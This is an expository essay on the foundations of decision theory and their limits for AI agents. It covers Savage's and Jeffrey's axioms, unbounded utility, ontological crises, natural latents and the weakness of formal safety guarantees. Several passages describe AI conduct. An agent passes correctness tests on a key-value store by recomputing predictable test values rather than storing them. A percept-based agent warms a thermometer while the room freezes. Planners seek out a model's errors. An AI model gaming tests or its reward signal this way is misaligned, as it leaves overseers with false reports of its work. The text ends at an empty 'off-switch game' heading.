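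This works only if naming an egg doesn't affect the eggs. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) makes the assumption explicit: neither the act nor the menu of available acts changes the state. A student who uses "pass" and "fail" as states violates it:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | 9 | −1 |
| Don't revise | 10 | 0 |

Not revising is better by 1 in each column, so it has the higher expected utility whatever probability she gives to passing. This reasoning fails because revising affects whether she passes. She can fix the table by using the states "I pass either way", "I pass only if I revise" and "I fail either way". Revising is then better if she gives "I pass only if I revise" a probability above 10 percent. These states are dependency hypotheses like Lewis's, so she must already have a view of what her act can influence.

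The theorem also needs constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage uses them to define preferences between outcomes. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that Savage's proof requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. The cook must rank this impossible act alongside the real options. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of unequal value are enough, as long as each act has only finitely many possible outcomes.

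Finally, Savage needs states that the agent can divide without end. Suppose she would rather bet on event C than on event B. There must be a way to divide the states into parts so small that adding any one of them to B would not change her mind. Savage suggests dividing them by the sequence of results from repeated coin tosses. If C has probability 0.501 and B has 0.5, ten tosses of a fair coin are enough, because each of the 1,024 sequences has a probability just under 0.001. Events closer in probability need more tosses, and the postulate sets no limit on how close they can be.

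With a finite list of states, preferences usually narrow down the probabilities without determining them exactly, and sometimes no probabilities fit. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg ranked the events built from five states in a way that obeys the usual rules for "more likely than" but matches no numerical probabilities.

### Running out of distinguishable states

Physics may not allow endless division. Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the entropy of matter with energy $E$ in a region of size $R$ is at most a constant times $RE$. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), Bekenstein's terms were ambiguous, and the version that Casini later proved does not fully capture the original idea. A related limit from the study of black holes depends only on the area $A$ of the region's boundary:

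$$S_{\max}=\frac{A}{4\,l_P^2},$$

where $l_P$ is the Planck length, about $1.6\times10^{-35}$ metres. *The strong and weak holographic principles* notes that this area limit is logically weaker than the energy limit, so objections to the energy version do not necessarily count against it.

For a sphere with a radius of one metre, the area limit is about $1.7\times10^{70}$ bits, so the sphere could not store the results of $10^{71}$ coin tosses. *The Bekenstein Bound, Topological Quantum Field Theory and Pluralistic Quantum Field Theory* explains that, under such a limit, finitely many yes-or-no answers would completely specify whatever is inside. *Quantum incompatibility of Born probabilities* (2026) concludes that a finite laboratory cannot hold an unlimited number of perfectly distinguishable records.

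This contradicts Savage's postulate only if the agent's states describe a bounded region. But they may describe the whole universe and its future, and if either is infinite, they can include any number of tosses. If both are finite, the contradiction remains but has little practical effect. An agent that considers all sequences of 100 tosses equally likely can use bets on them to determine any other probability to within about $10^{-30}$. Savage's proof also needs at least as many events as there are real numbers, while Gaifman and Liu's needs only a countable collection, which they build as the limit of a series of finite models. A physical agent could use one of the finite models, although only the limit satisfies the postulate exactly.

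### Small worlds

If states include everything relevant, a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live. Savage takes this as the ideal but calls it ridiculous in practice. People instead use coarser descriptions, which he calls "small worlds". Each state of a small world groups many complete states, and each outcome is really an act with uncertain results. In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping $1,000. Jones may treat each as a sure enjoyment, but the convertible's value depends on whether a long holiday somewhere warm works out.

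Adding such details can change the value of a decision. Suppose the walker has lost her umbrella and is offered a ticket that wins her a new one if it rains tomorrow. An umbrella would be worth 10 to her if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. The chance of rain is 0.6, so an umbrella is worth 6.8 on average. Multiplying this average by the chance of winning gives a coarse value for the ticket of 0.6 × 6.8 = 4.08. But she wins the umbrella only when it rains, so the ticket is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A sure gain of 5 is therefore better than the ticket under the coarse calculation but worse under the finer one.

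Savage found that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. Let $h$ and $g$ be the values of two prizes, here an umbrella and nothing. If $P$ gives the agent's probabilities in the complete world, its bets in the small world reveal

$$Q(B)=P(B)\,\frac{\mathbf{E}[h-g\mid B]}{\mathbf{E}[h-g]}.$$

For the walker, $Q(\text{rain})$ is 0.6 × 10/6.8, or about 0.88. She ranks bets for umbrellas correctly, but anyone who inferred her beliefs from those bets would conclude that she thinks rain is 88 percent likely.

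$Q$ equals $P$ when the difference in value between the prizes doesn't depend on the event, as when someone draws numbered lottery tickets from a drum. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he could not find a usable test and called this "ground for caution". To apply the condition directly, one needs values from the complete world. The refinement here also uses only states the walker already understands. States she has never conceived of raise further problems.

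### Propositions instead of states

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions, including ones such as "I take the umbrella", and there is no separation between states, acts and outcomes. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for the theory in 1966. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends this framework for agents that are part of the world. In it, an agent can have beliefs about its own acts and need not rank combinations it considers impossible. Savage's theory, by contrast, requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

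One of Bolker's axioms is averaging: if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" ranks between them. The utility formula satisfies this by weighting each proposition by its own probability:

$$U(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Another axiom, impartiality, provides a test of equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better or worse than both. Then "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good only if A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every suitable C.

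Bolker's theorem also needs an atomless algebra, meaning that every proposition the agent considers possible divides into narrower ones. In an example from Broome's (1990) *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, a swimmer may or may not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. No proposition describes a final outcome, so each one's value depends on the agent's beliefs about what it would involve. The theory therefore avoids Savage's constant acts but still requires propositions to divide endlessly, which raises the same question about finitely many distinguishable states.

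The theory also lets an observer infer less about the agent's beliefs. Suppose a dry day and a wet day each have probability 0.5, with utilities of 1 and −1. Multiplying each proposition's probability by $1+0.5U$, where $U$ is its utility, and dividing its utility by the same number gives a dry day probability 0.75 and utility 2/3, and a wet day probability 0.25 and utility −2. As long as every original utility is above −2, the new numbers represent the same preferences. Preferences fix the probabilities only if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

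Jeffrey's formula faces the same causal objection here as in Newcomb's problem. In Broome's example, a government does better to expand the money supply whatever the public expects, but the formula favours not expanding it because the public usually predicts the government's choice correctly. Broome accepts that the government should expand, and defends the formula as a measure of how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that an agent can use a causal rule within Jeffrey's framework, although the agent then needs a way to represent what its acts influence.

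The framework might also suit quantum mechanics, whose propositions do not combine like ordinary ones. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalls studying averaging in the hope of proving theorems about such propositions and never coming close, and leaves it as a challenge to find a useful decision theory for them.

### The St Petersburg game

Savage's theorem gives utility upper and lower limits, while Jeffrey's theory allows utility without limits. The St Petersburg game shows what is at stake. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2^n$ dollars if that happens on toss $n$. The expected payment is

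$$\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac18\cdot8+\cdots=1+1+1+\cdots,$$

which is infinite. Yet the player has an even chance of winning no more than $2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25 to play.

No casino could pay all the prizes. If the casino can pay at most $2^{30}$ dollars, a little over a billion, the game's expected value is only $31. This limit removes the problem when the prizes are in money, but not when they are in utility, which may have no such limit.

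Daniel Bernoulli, who published the problem in 1738, suggested that utility is the logarithm of wealth. For a player who starts with nothing, the game is then as good as a sure $4. But if the prize is $2^{2^n}$ dollars, the expected logarithm is infinite again. Gabriel Cramer had already seen the need for a limit on utility. Savage also finds it preposterous that someone with a million dollars and logarithmic utility would be indifferent between keeping it and tossing a coin for either $10,000 or $100 million.

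Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the seven postulates imply bounded utility. Because events can be divided endlessly, there are events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent must consider acts that attach any prize to each of them. If utility were unbounded, some of these acts would have infinite value. Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow this construction, because each prize keeps its actual probability. But with unbounded utility, value is then finite only if those probabilities fall fast enough as the prizes grow, and under a universal prior they don't.

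### Unbounded utility and computable environments

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that expected utility breaks down under these conditions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower limit for that probability from the environment's code.
- Utility depends only on the agent's complete sequence of percepts.
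- Utility has no upper limit, and for any level, a program can find a finite run of percepts that guarantees at least that much utility whatever comes later.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent therefore can't use expected utility to choose between any two policies.

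The proof uses environments that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, compute some large number $N$, and then supply percepts worth at least $N$ whatever the agent does. Making such a program slightly longer lowers its probability by a limited factor but may make $N$ vastly larger. For example, a 200-bit program has a weight of about $6\times10^{-61}$ but might print $10^{10^{100}}$. The largest number that programs up to a given length can print eventually outgrows every computable function of that length, while the lower limits on their probabilities shrink at a computable rate. Infinitely many of these environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the sum, so it cannot converge, however much evidence the agent has gathered.

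De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. Utility could depend on something other than percepts, it could be uncomputable, or the agent could consider fewer environments. The simplest solution is to bound utility, as AIXI does by limiting its rewards and horizon. A finite universe would not be enough on its own, because an agent that is uncertain of the universe's maximum size still gives some probability to larger worlds.

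Even with bounded utility, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that should eventually take an action but always does better by waiting one more step. For example, utility might be $1-1/t$ if the agent takes the action at step $t$ and 0 if it never does. They rule this out by requiring utility to be continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it.

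### Infinitely many places

If the universe is infinite, total value can be undefined even for an agent that knows everything about it. Suppose there are infinitely many inhabited planets, each with a value of 1. An act that raises one planet's value to 2 leaves the total infinite and the average unchanged. If infinitely many planets have a value of 1 and infinitely many have −1, the total depends on the order of counting, and nothing about the planets makes one order correct. Counting a good planet, then a bad one, and so on keeps the running total at 0 or 1, while counting two good planets for each bad one makes it grow forever.

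Bounding utility doesn't solve the problem of infinite value. If the bound applies only to each planet's value, the total across infinitely many planets can still be infinite. If utility is a bounded function of the total $T$, such as $T/(T+1)$, it approaches its maximum of 1 as $T$ grows. In a universe where $T$ is infinite, utility is already at that maximum, so no good act can raise it.

Discounting by distance can make the total finite, but the ranking of acts then depends on where the agent lives. Suppose the planets lie in a line, and each has 90 percent of the weight of the next one closer to the agent. A gain of 1 on the agent's own planet then outweighs a gain of 2 seven planets away, but an agent living on that distant planet would rank the two gains the other way. Discounting also doesn't make the total finite if values grow faster with distance than the weights shrink.

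Another reply is to count only the differences between acts, planet by planet. Raising one planet's value from 1 to 2 is then an improvement of 1, however many other planets there are. This works if each act affects finitely many places. If an act's effects keep spreading, there may be infinitely many differences, and their sum may be infinite or depend on the order in which they are added. If an act changes which planets or people exist, it may also be unclear which ones to compare.

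EDT makes the difficulty worse. If each region has finitely many distinguishable states and the contents of infinitely many regions vary at random, the agent almost certainly has infinitely many exact copies. An EDT agent expects them all to do what it does. If one act gives one person a gain of 1 and another gives a different person a gain of 2, both benefits are infinite when summed over the copies, so comparing totals doesn't favor either act. The agent could compare the benefits per copy instead, but that requires a further rule. A CDT agent that counts only the effects of its own act avoids this particular problem.

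### Bets that multiply wealth

Expected values can also mislead when every amount is finite. Suppose a fair coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The expected factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so the typical factor per round is $\sqrt{0.9}$, about 0.95.

If many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their expected final wealth is about $13,150 per person. Yet someone who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends with 52 cents, and only about 14 percent of players finish ahead. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that a few extremely lucky players dominate the average. About two thirds of the expected wealth comes from players who get at least 70 heads, which happens to about one player in 25,000.

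A process is ergodic if the average over many copies at one time equals the average over a long time for one copy. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that expected values are meaningful only if there are many copies or the process is ergodic, and that a person deciding about their own wealth usually has neither. They propose judging a gamble by its average growth over time, without a utility function. Here the growth rate is

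$$g=\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.6\approx-0.053,$$

so the gambler should refuse. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) applies the same idea to the St Petersburg game. By this rule, someone with $1,000 should pay at most about $11 to play, and someone with a million at most about $21.

The result depends on what the gambler can do with the money. Someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round has a typical gain of about 0.6 percent. Three people who each toss their own coin and share their combined wealth equally after every round have a typical gain of about 1.6 percent, even though each stakes everything.

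Economists reply that expected utility theory has not recommended maximizing expected money since Bernoulli. With logarithmic utility, the expected change in utility is the same −0.053, so the theory also recommends refusing the gamble. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) explains that maximizing growth is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, where utility is logarithmic if gains multiply wealth and proportional to money if they add to it.

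Savage's expectations are averages over one agent's uncertainty, so they do not require many copies of the gambler. His theorem derives them from that agent's preferences. In 1971 Paul Samuelson objected to an earlier rule of maximizing growth. He argued that someone with a different attitude to risk need not prefer the strategy that almost certainly ends up ahead, even over a very long series of bets. Peters and Gell-Mann reply that utility functions are so general that they predict little. Their own rule makes the definite prediction that the same person will become more cautious when gains and losses multiply wealth instead of adding to it.

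## A fixed vocabulary for describing the world

A utility function needs a list of things to evaluate. In Savage's theory the list contains outcomes, in Jeffrey's it contains propositions, and both theories give the agent the complete list at the start. The list comes from the agent's ontology, the set of states and objects it uses to describe the world. An agent that learns a better theory of physics may find that the new theory does not include some of the things it valued. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

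In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers can use classical physics to define temperature by how fast the atoms move. The agent then learns quantum theory, in which atoms are not sharply defined objects and need not appear in the basic description. It can now better predict what happens in the region, but its goal refers to things that its new theory may not contain.

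Quantum physicists still talk about temperature, so the agent could look for a translation, but it would find more than one. It could use the particles' average kinetic energy or the modern definition, which depends on how a system's entropy changes with its energy. The two agree closely for the air in a warm room but differ near absolute zero, because quantum particles keep some kinetic energy however cold they are. If the agent had only ever worked in warm rooms, nothing in its experience or its original goal would favor one translation over the other.

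### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposes a method for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state changes with probabilities that depend on the act and the previous state, and the agent receives a percept with probabilities that depend on the new state. For the old model, let $T_0^x$ be the matrix of probabilities for moving between states after act $x$, and $A_0$ the matrix of probabilities for each percept in each state. The new model has the same acts and percepts, and its matrices are $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

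The method looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. A new state is then worth the average value of the old states it maps to:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{r}\phi(r\mid s)\,U_0(r).$$

To choose $\phi$, the method also needs a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. Take a new state, translate it into old states with $\phi$, let the old model predict the effect of an act, and translate the result back with $\psi$. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should give the right percepts. De Blanc picks the pair of maps that minimizes the total mismatch,

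$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ adds up the relative entropies between matching columns of two matrices. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in the terms for percepts, but de Blanc's explanation describes this version.)

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them step by step, and settled on several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column adds a second goal, which de Blanc does not consider. It values the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and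 3.

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if old cells were worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The two models don't match perfectly, because crossing the corridor takes three moves in one and four in the other. An agent that moves right from the left end will certainly be in new cell 2, but going through the old model gives this outcome a probability of only 71.5 percent.

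The second goal shows a limit of the method. The new values rise by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, but a programmer might have preferred four equal steps of 0.75. The mismatch formula gives no basis for choosing between the two, because it measures only how well the maps preserve predictions.

The method can even reverse a goal. Suppose an agent wants a coin to show heads, and the coin is in a sealed box that the agent can turn over but never open. Both models include the coin. Neither mapping heads to heads nor mapping heads to tails produces a mismatch, because turning the box swaps the two states on either map and the agent perceives the same thing in both states. The agent might therefore come to want tails. Requiring the maps to preserve the agent's current beliefs would help only if the agent thought one side more likely than the other.

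De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't yet cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or agents that get new sensors or motors, so it is some way from handling the temperature example. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought any specific algorithm was premature while so many philosophical questions about choosing an ontology remained open. Another asked why de Blanc uses relative entropy, whose value changes if the two distributions are swapped. He always puts the model's own matrix first, which gives an infinite penalty to any translation that rules out something the model allows, but he doesn't argue for this choice in the paper.

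### An agent that never leaves its ontology

One objection is that a well-designed agent would never have such a crisis. If its prior and its utility function use the same ontology, it can evaluate every hypothesis it can believe. Evidence changes the probabilities of those hypotheses but never introduces one the agent can't evaluate.

Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that the corridor has four cells and each move has a 1 percent chance of failing. In the real corridor, every crossing takes four moves, so the agent concludes that exactly one move failed each time. It saw the first move leave one end and the last move reach the other, so the failure must have been the second or third move. Under its hypothesis, this has a probability of about 1.94 percent per crossing. After ten crossings, the agent's record has a probability of about $8\times10^{-18}$, but it has no other hypothesis.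 Its goal still applies, and it achieves the goal because it can see the right end, though it is wrong about what lies between the ends.

A richer prior would prevent this confusion but could attach the goal to the wrong thing. Suppose the temperature agent's prior covers every possible world of classical atoms. In some of those worlds, the atoms form a computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's sensors. If quantum theory is true, such a hypothesis will predict the agent's percepts better than any ordinary classical one. The only atoms in that world are outside the simulation, so a goal about moving atoms now applies to the computer's hardware instead of the room. The utility function still returns a value, but it no longer measures what its programmers intended.

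The objection is therefore right that such an agent never needs to translate its goal, but someone must still decide what the goal means under every hypothesis in the prior. De Blanc similarly proposes that programmers specify utilities by hand in one ontology and use the method to extend them to all the others before switching the agent on. This would avoid the crisis, but the agent would have no reason to correct a bad translation.

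### Goals over percepts

AIXI needs no translation. Its environment programs can describe the world in any terms, because AIXI uses only the percepts they produce, and the reward is part of each percept. When AIXI shifts weight from classical programs to quantum ones, the reward channel stays the same.

The drawback is that the goal is no longer about the world. If the agent's goal is for a thermometer to read 20 degrees, it can put the thermometer in a cup of warm water and let the room freeze. The delusion box is the extreme case, since it lets the agent write its own percepts. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because any reward signal is a proxy for what the agent's builders want. A goal over percepts also ranks two worlds equally if they look the same to the agent, so it can't include keeping the room warm after the agent has shut down.

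The wording of a goal over percepts can also depend on the old physics. Suppose the programmers want the corridor agent to stand in the second cell from the left. The middle cells look alike, so the programmers have to define the cell by how the agent got there. They could choose "one step right from the left end" or "two steps left from the right end". In a corridor of four cells, both lead to cell 2. In a corridor of five, the first leads to cell 2 and the second to cell 3. Either wording still applies, so the agent has no crisis, but the programmers' choice of wording now determines where it stands.

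The set of percepts must stay fixed too. If engineers give the agent a better camera, someone has to decide which old image each new one corresponds to, which is a smaller version of the translation problem.

### New possibilities and old probabilities

Philosophers and economists study the related problem of growing awareness, or how beliefs should change when an agent thinks of a possibility for the first time. Bayesian updating has no rule for this, because it only shifts probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind.

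The best-known rule comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They build states out of acts and consequences, so that a state specifies which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act raises it to eight by splitting each old state in two. The rule is that old states keep their relative probabilities:

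$$\frac{P^{+}(s)}{P^{+}(s')}=\frac{P(s)}{P(s')},$$

where $P$ is the agent's probability before the discovery and $P^{+}$ its probability afterwards. If a discovery splits the old states, the rule applies to the sets of new states that replace them.

Karni and Vierø prove that this follows from axioms about preferences. The agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery. Its rankings of lotteries over old consequences and of acts that differ only in old states don't change. The old consequences also keep their utilities.

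Suppose the walker, who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, hears about hail for the first time and gives it 0.1. Under the rule, the probability of rain falls to 0.54 and that of dry weather to 0.36. The theorem determines neither the 0.1 nor how bad a hailstorm would be. If hail would wreck her umbrella (−20) but only sting her if she didn't have it (−5), taking the umbrella is now worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. Leaving it is worth 0.36 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1, so she now leaves it behind. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's first probabilities either.

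They apply the same rule when an agent learns that something it considered impossible can happen. Under Newton's mechanics, light from a moving flashlight should travel faster than light from one at rest, but physicists had to accept that it doesn't. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero, which was the basis of Wei Dai's objection to Solomonoff's prior. A later version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also lets a discovery rule out states that the agent had considered possible.

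Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule fails whenever a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Before anyone had thought of special relativity, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. Learning of the theory and accepting it changed how likely they considered each answer relative to the other. In an everyday case, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, though you had already considered both possibilities.

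Their third case divides the existing possibilities more finely without adding new ones. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you give each genre a probability of one half. You then realize that the film's language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner prefers simple films, so you are 90 percent sure that the language is easy. You also associate simple language with thrillers, and estimate that two thirds of films in easy language are thrillers, compared with a quarter of those in difficult language. The probability of a thriller then rises to 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/4, or about 63 percent.

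A defender could say that you first become aware of the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing prompts the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead argues that an agent must revise its set of possibilities before a rule such as Karni and Vierø's can extend its probabilities to the new set. Schipper (2025) keeps the rule but gives the agent a degree of confidence in each of several priors. A discovery can then make the agent switch to another prior, so it may appear from outside to break the rule.

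An agent might prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can give this a clear meaning, since it would need to grasp the whole set of possibilities it hasn't thought of. Even if it can, it also needs a utility to make a choice, and it can't tell how good an outcome would be if it can't describe it.

Reverse Bayesianism assumes that the old consequences remain meaningful and keep their utilities, so it doesn't solve de Blanc's problem. The temperature agent's new theory may not contain the objects its utility function refers to. The agent needs some reason to expect that the concepts it cares about will reappear there.

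### Concepts that a new theory must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that some concepts must reappear under certain conditions. A latent variable is something unobserved that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to know when any latent variable Bob might use is sure to determine hers.

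Two people can make the same predictions even if one can't work out the other's latent variable from their own. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days, and their reports match on 90 percent of days. Alice's latent variable is whether the first station reports rain, and Bob's is whether the second does. Each variable fully accounts for the correlation between the reports, and Alice and Bob make identical predictions. But Bob can't work out Alice's variable from his own, because the two differ on one day in ten.

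A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{mediation:}\quad P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

$$\text{redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

Mediation means that the two observables are independent once $\Lambda$ is known. $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means that either observable alone determines $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of any variable Bob might use that satisfies mediation. Once Bob's variable is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, but each determines Alice's variable. Two independent quantities can both determine a third only if the third is constant, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

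They also prove the converse for any variable of Alice's that meets the mediation condition. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of his only if each observable determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. If Bob's variable falls short of mediation by at most $\varepsilon_{med}$ bits and Alice's falls short of redundancy by at most $\varepsilon_{red}$ bits, then knowing Bob's variable leaves at most $\varepsilon_{med}+2\varepsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If the weather stations matched on 99.9 percent of days, this limit would be about 0.02 bits. At 90 percent it would be 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, since a yes-or-no question has at most one bit of uncertainty.

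Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, which they offer as intuition and do not prove. Any moderately large chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Because molecular motion is chaotic, chunks that are not too close together should also be nearly independent once the temperature is known. Temperature should therefore be approximately natural, and de Blanc's agent could look for it in quantum theory even if the theory had no atoms.

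The guarantee also requires both theories to describe the same observables and give them the same probabilities. Thermometer readings might qualify, but the positions and speeds of classical atoms would not. The proof allows for some error in mediation and redundancy, but it does not cover disagreement about the observables. An agent usually changes its theory of physics because the old one made wrong predictions somewhere, so it can rely on the theorem only for parts of the world where the old predictions were right.

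Many concepts fail the redundancy condition but meet a weaker, "stochastic" one. Suppose the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a variable meets the weaker condition, there is also one that meets the stronger condition with a comparable error. In this example, that variable would be whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror.

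*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof of the conjecture in 2025, but one step was invalid. In August 2026 Lorell, working with AI models, proved the conjecture for two observables with finitely many values, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. The stronger variable's total error is at most a fixed multiple of the weaker one's. The multiple was 1,771 in Lorell's first proof, and later contributions reduced it to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the true figure is about 2. The difference matters in practice, because a multiple of 96 allows a total error of 0.96 bits in the stronger variable when the weaker one's is 0.01 bits.

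Wentworth and Lorell also hope that different minds will tend to arrive at natural latents without coordinating. A natural latent contains the least information that can account for the connection between the observables, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. This argument is informal, and nobody has proved that the things people value are natural latents. Some goals clearly are not, because an agent can care which side of the coin in the sealed box is up even though no observation reveals it, and the redundancy condition then fails. In that case, a new theory could make all the same predictions without any term for what the agent wanted.

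## What follows for safety guarantees about AI

A guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a property whenever listed conditions hold. If the system is an AI that acts in the world and the property is safety, the conditions include assumptions about physics. Such a guarantee has the form

$$W\in\mathcal{M}\ \text{ and the boundary holds}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P_W(\text{failure})\leq\delta .$$

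Here $W$ is the real world, $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of worlds the proof covers, and $\delta$ is the proved limit on the probability of failure. The boundary is the Cartesian one, crossed only by the inputs and outputs included in the proof. If either condition is false, the proof is still correct, but it gives no information about how often the real system will fail.

The definition of failure can be wrong too. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that keeps values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But the test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated them on request instead of storing them. Nobody had written down the requirement that the program keep whatever values its users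 supply. Krentsel and colleagues call this omission a requirement gap. The test values also differed from those of real users, a mismatch they call a model gap. A formal proof closes neither gap, because it shows only that a program meets the written requirements in every situation the model allows.

### When the model is slightly wrong

A slightly inaccurate model can still give a useful limit over a short period. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model $M$ and the world $W$ give to any single event. Failure is an event, so

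$$P_W(\text{failure})\leq P_M(\text{failure})+d .$$

If engineers prove that the system fails in the model with probability at most 0.1 percent, and $d$ is 2 percent, the upper bound on its probability of failure in the real world is 2.1 percent. Proving that it never fails in the model would lower that bound only to 2 percent.

The distance can grow with every step. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the model's probabilities for the next step are off by at most $\varepsilon$. After $n$ steps,

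$$d\;\leq\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\;\leq\;n\varepsilon .$$

With an error $\varepsilon$ of one in a million per step, $d$ is at most 0.1 percent after 1,000 steps and about 10 percent after 100,000. After a million steps, which a controller acting ten times a second takes in 28 hours, adding up the errors gives a useless limit of 100 percent, and the tighter formula gives 63 percent. To keep $d$ below 1 percent for that long, the error would have to be no more than about one in a hundred million per step. Solomonoff's theorem can't supply such an $\varepsilon$ for a learned model, because it doesn't limit when the errors occur.

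These figures are worst cases, in which every error leads to failure. Many errors will be harmless, but a system that searches for the best plan tends to find the harmful ones. Suppose the model greatly overrates one plan in 10,000 and is right about the rest. A plan picked at random is unlikely to be overrated, but a planner that scores 100,000 plans will come across about ten overrated ones, and will probably choose one of them because they have the highest scores. Good predictions on ordinary test data therefore don't show that $d$ is small for the actions the system will take. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a model is safe to plan with.

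An exact prediction that is even slightly wrong makes $d$ as large as possible. If a model predicts with certainty that a thermometer will read 20.1 degrees and it reads 20.2, the event "it reads 20.1" has probability 1 in the model and 0 in the world, so $d$ is 1. Engineers can avoid this by measuring the distance only on events that matter for safety, or by using a model that allows a range of readings.

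### The off-switch game

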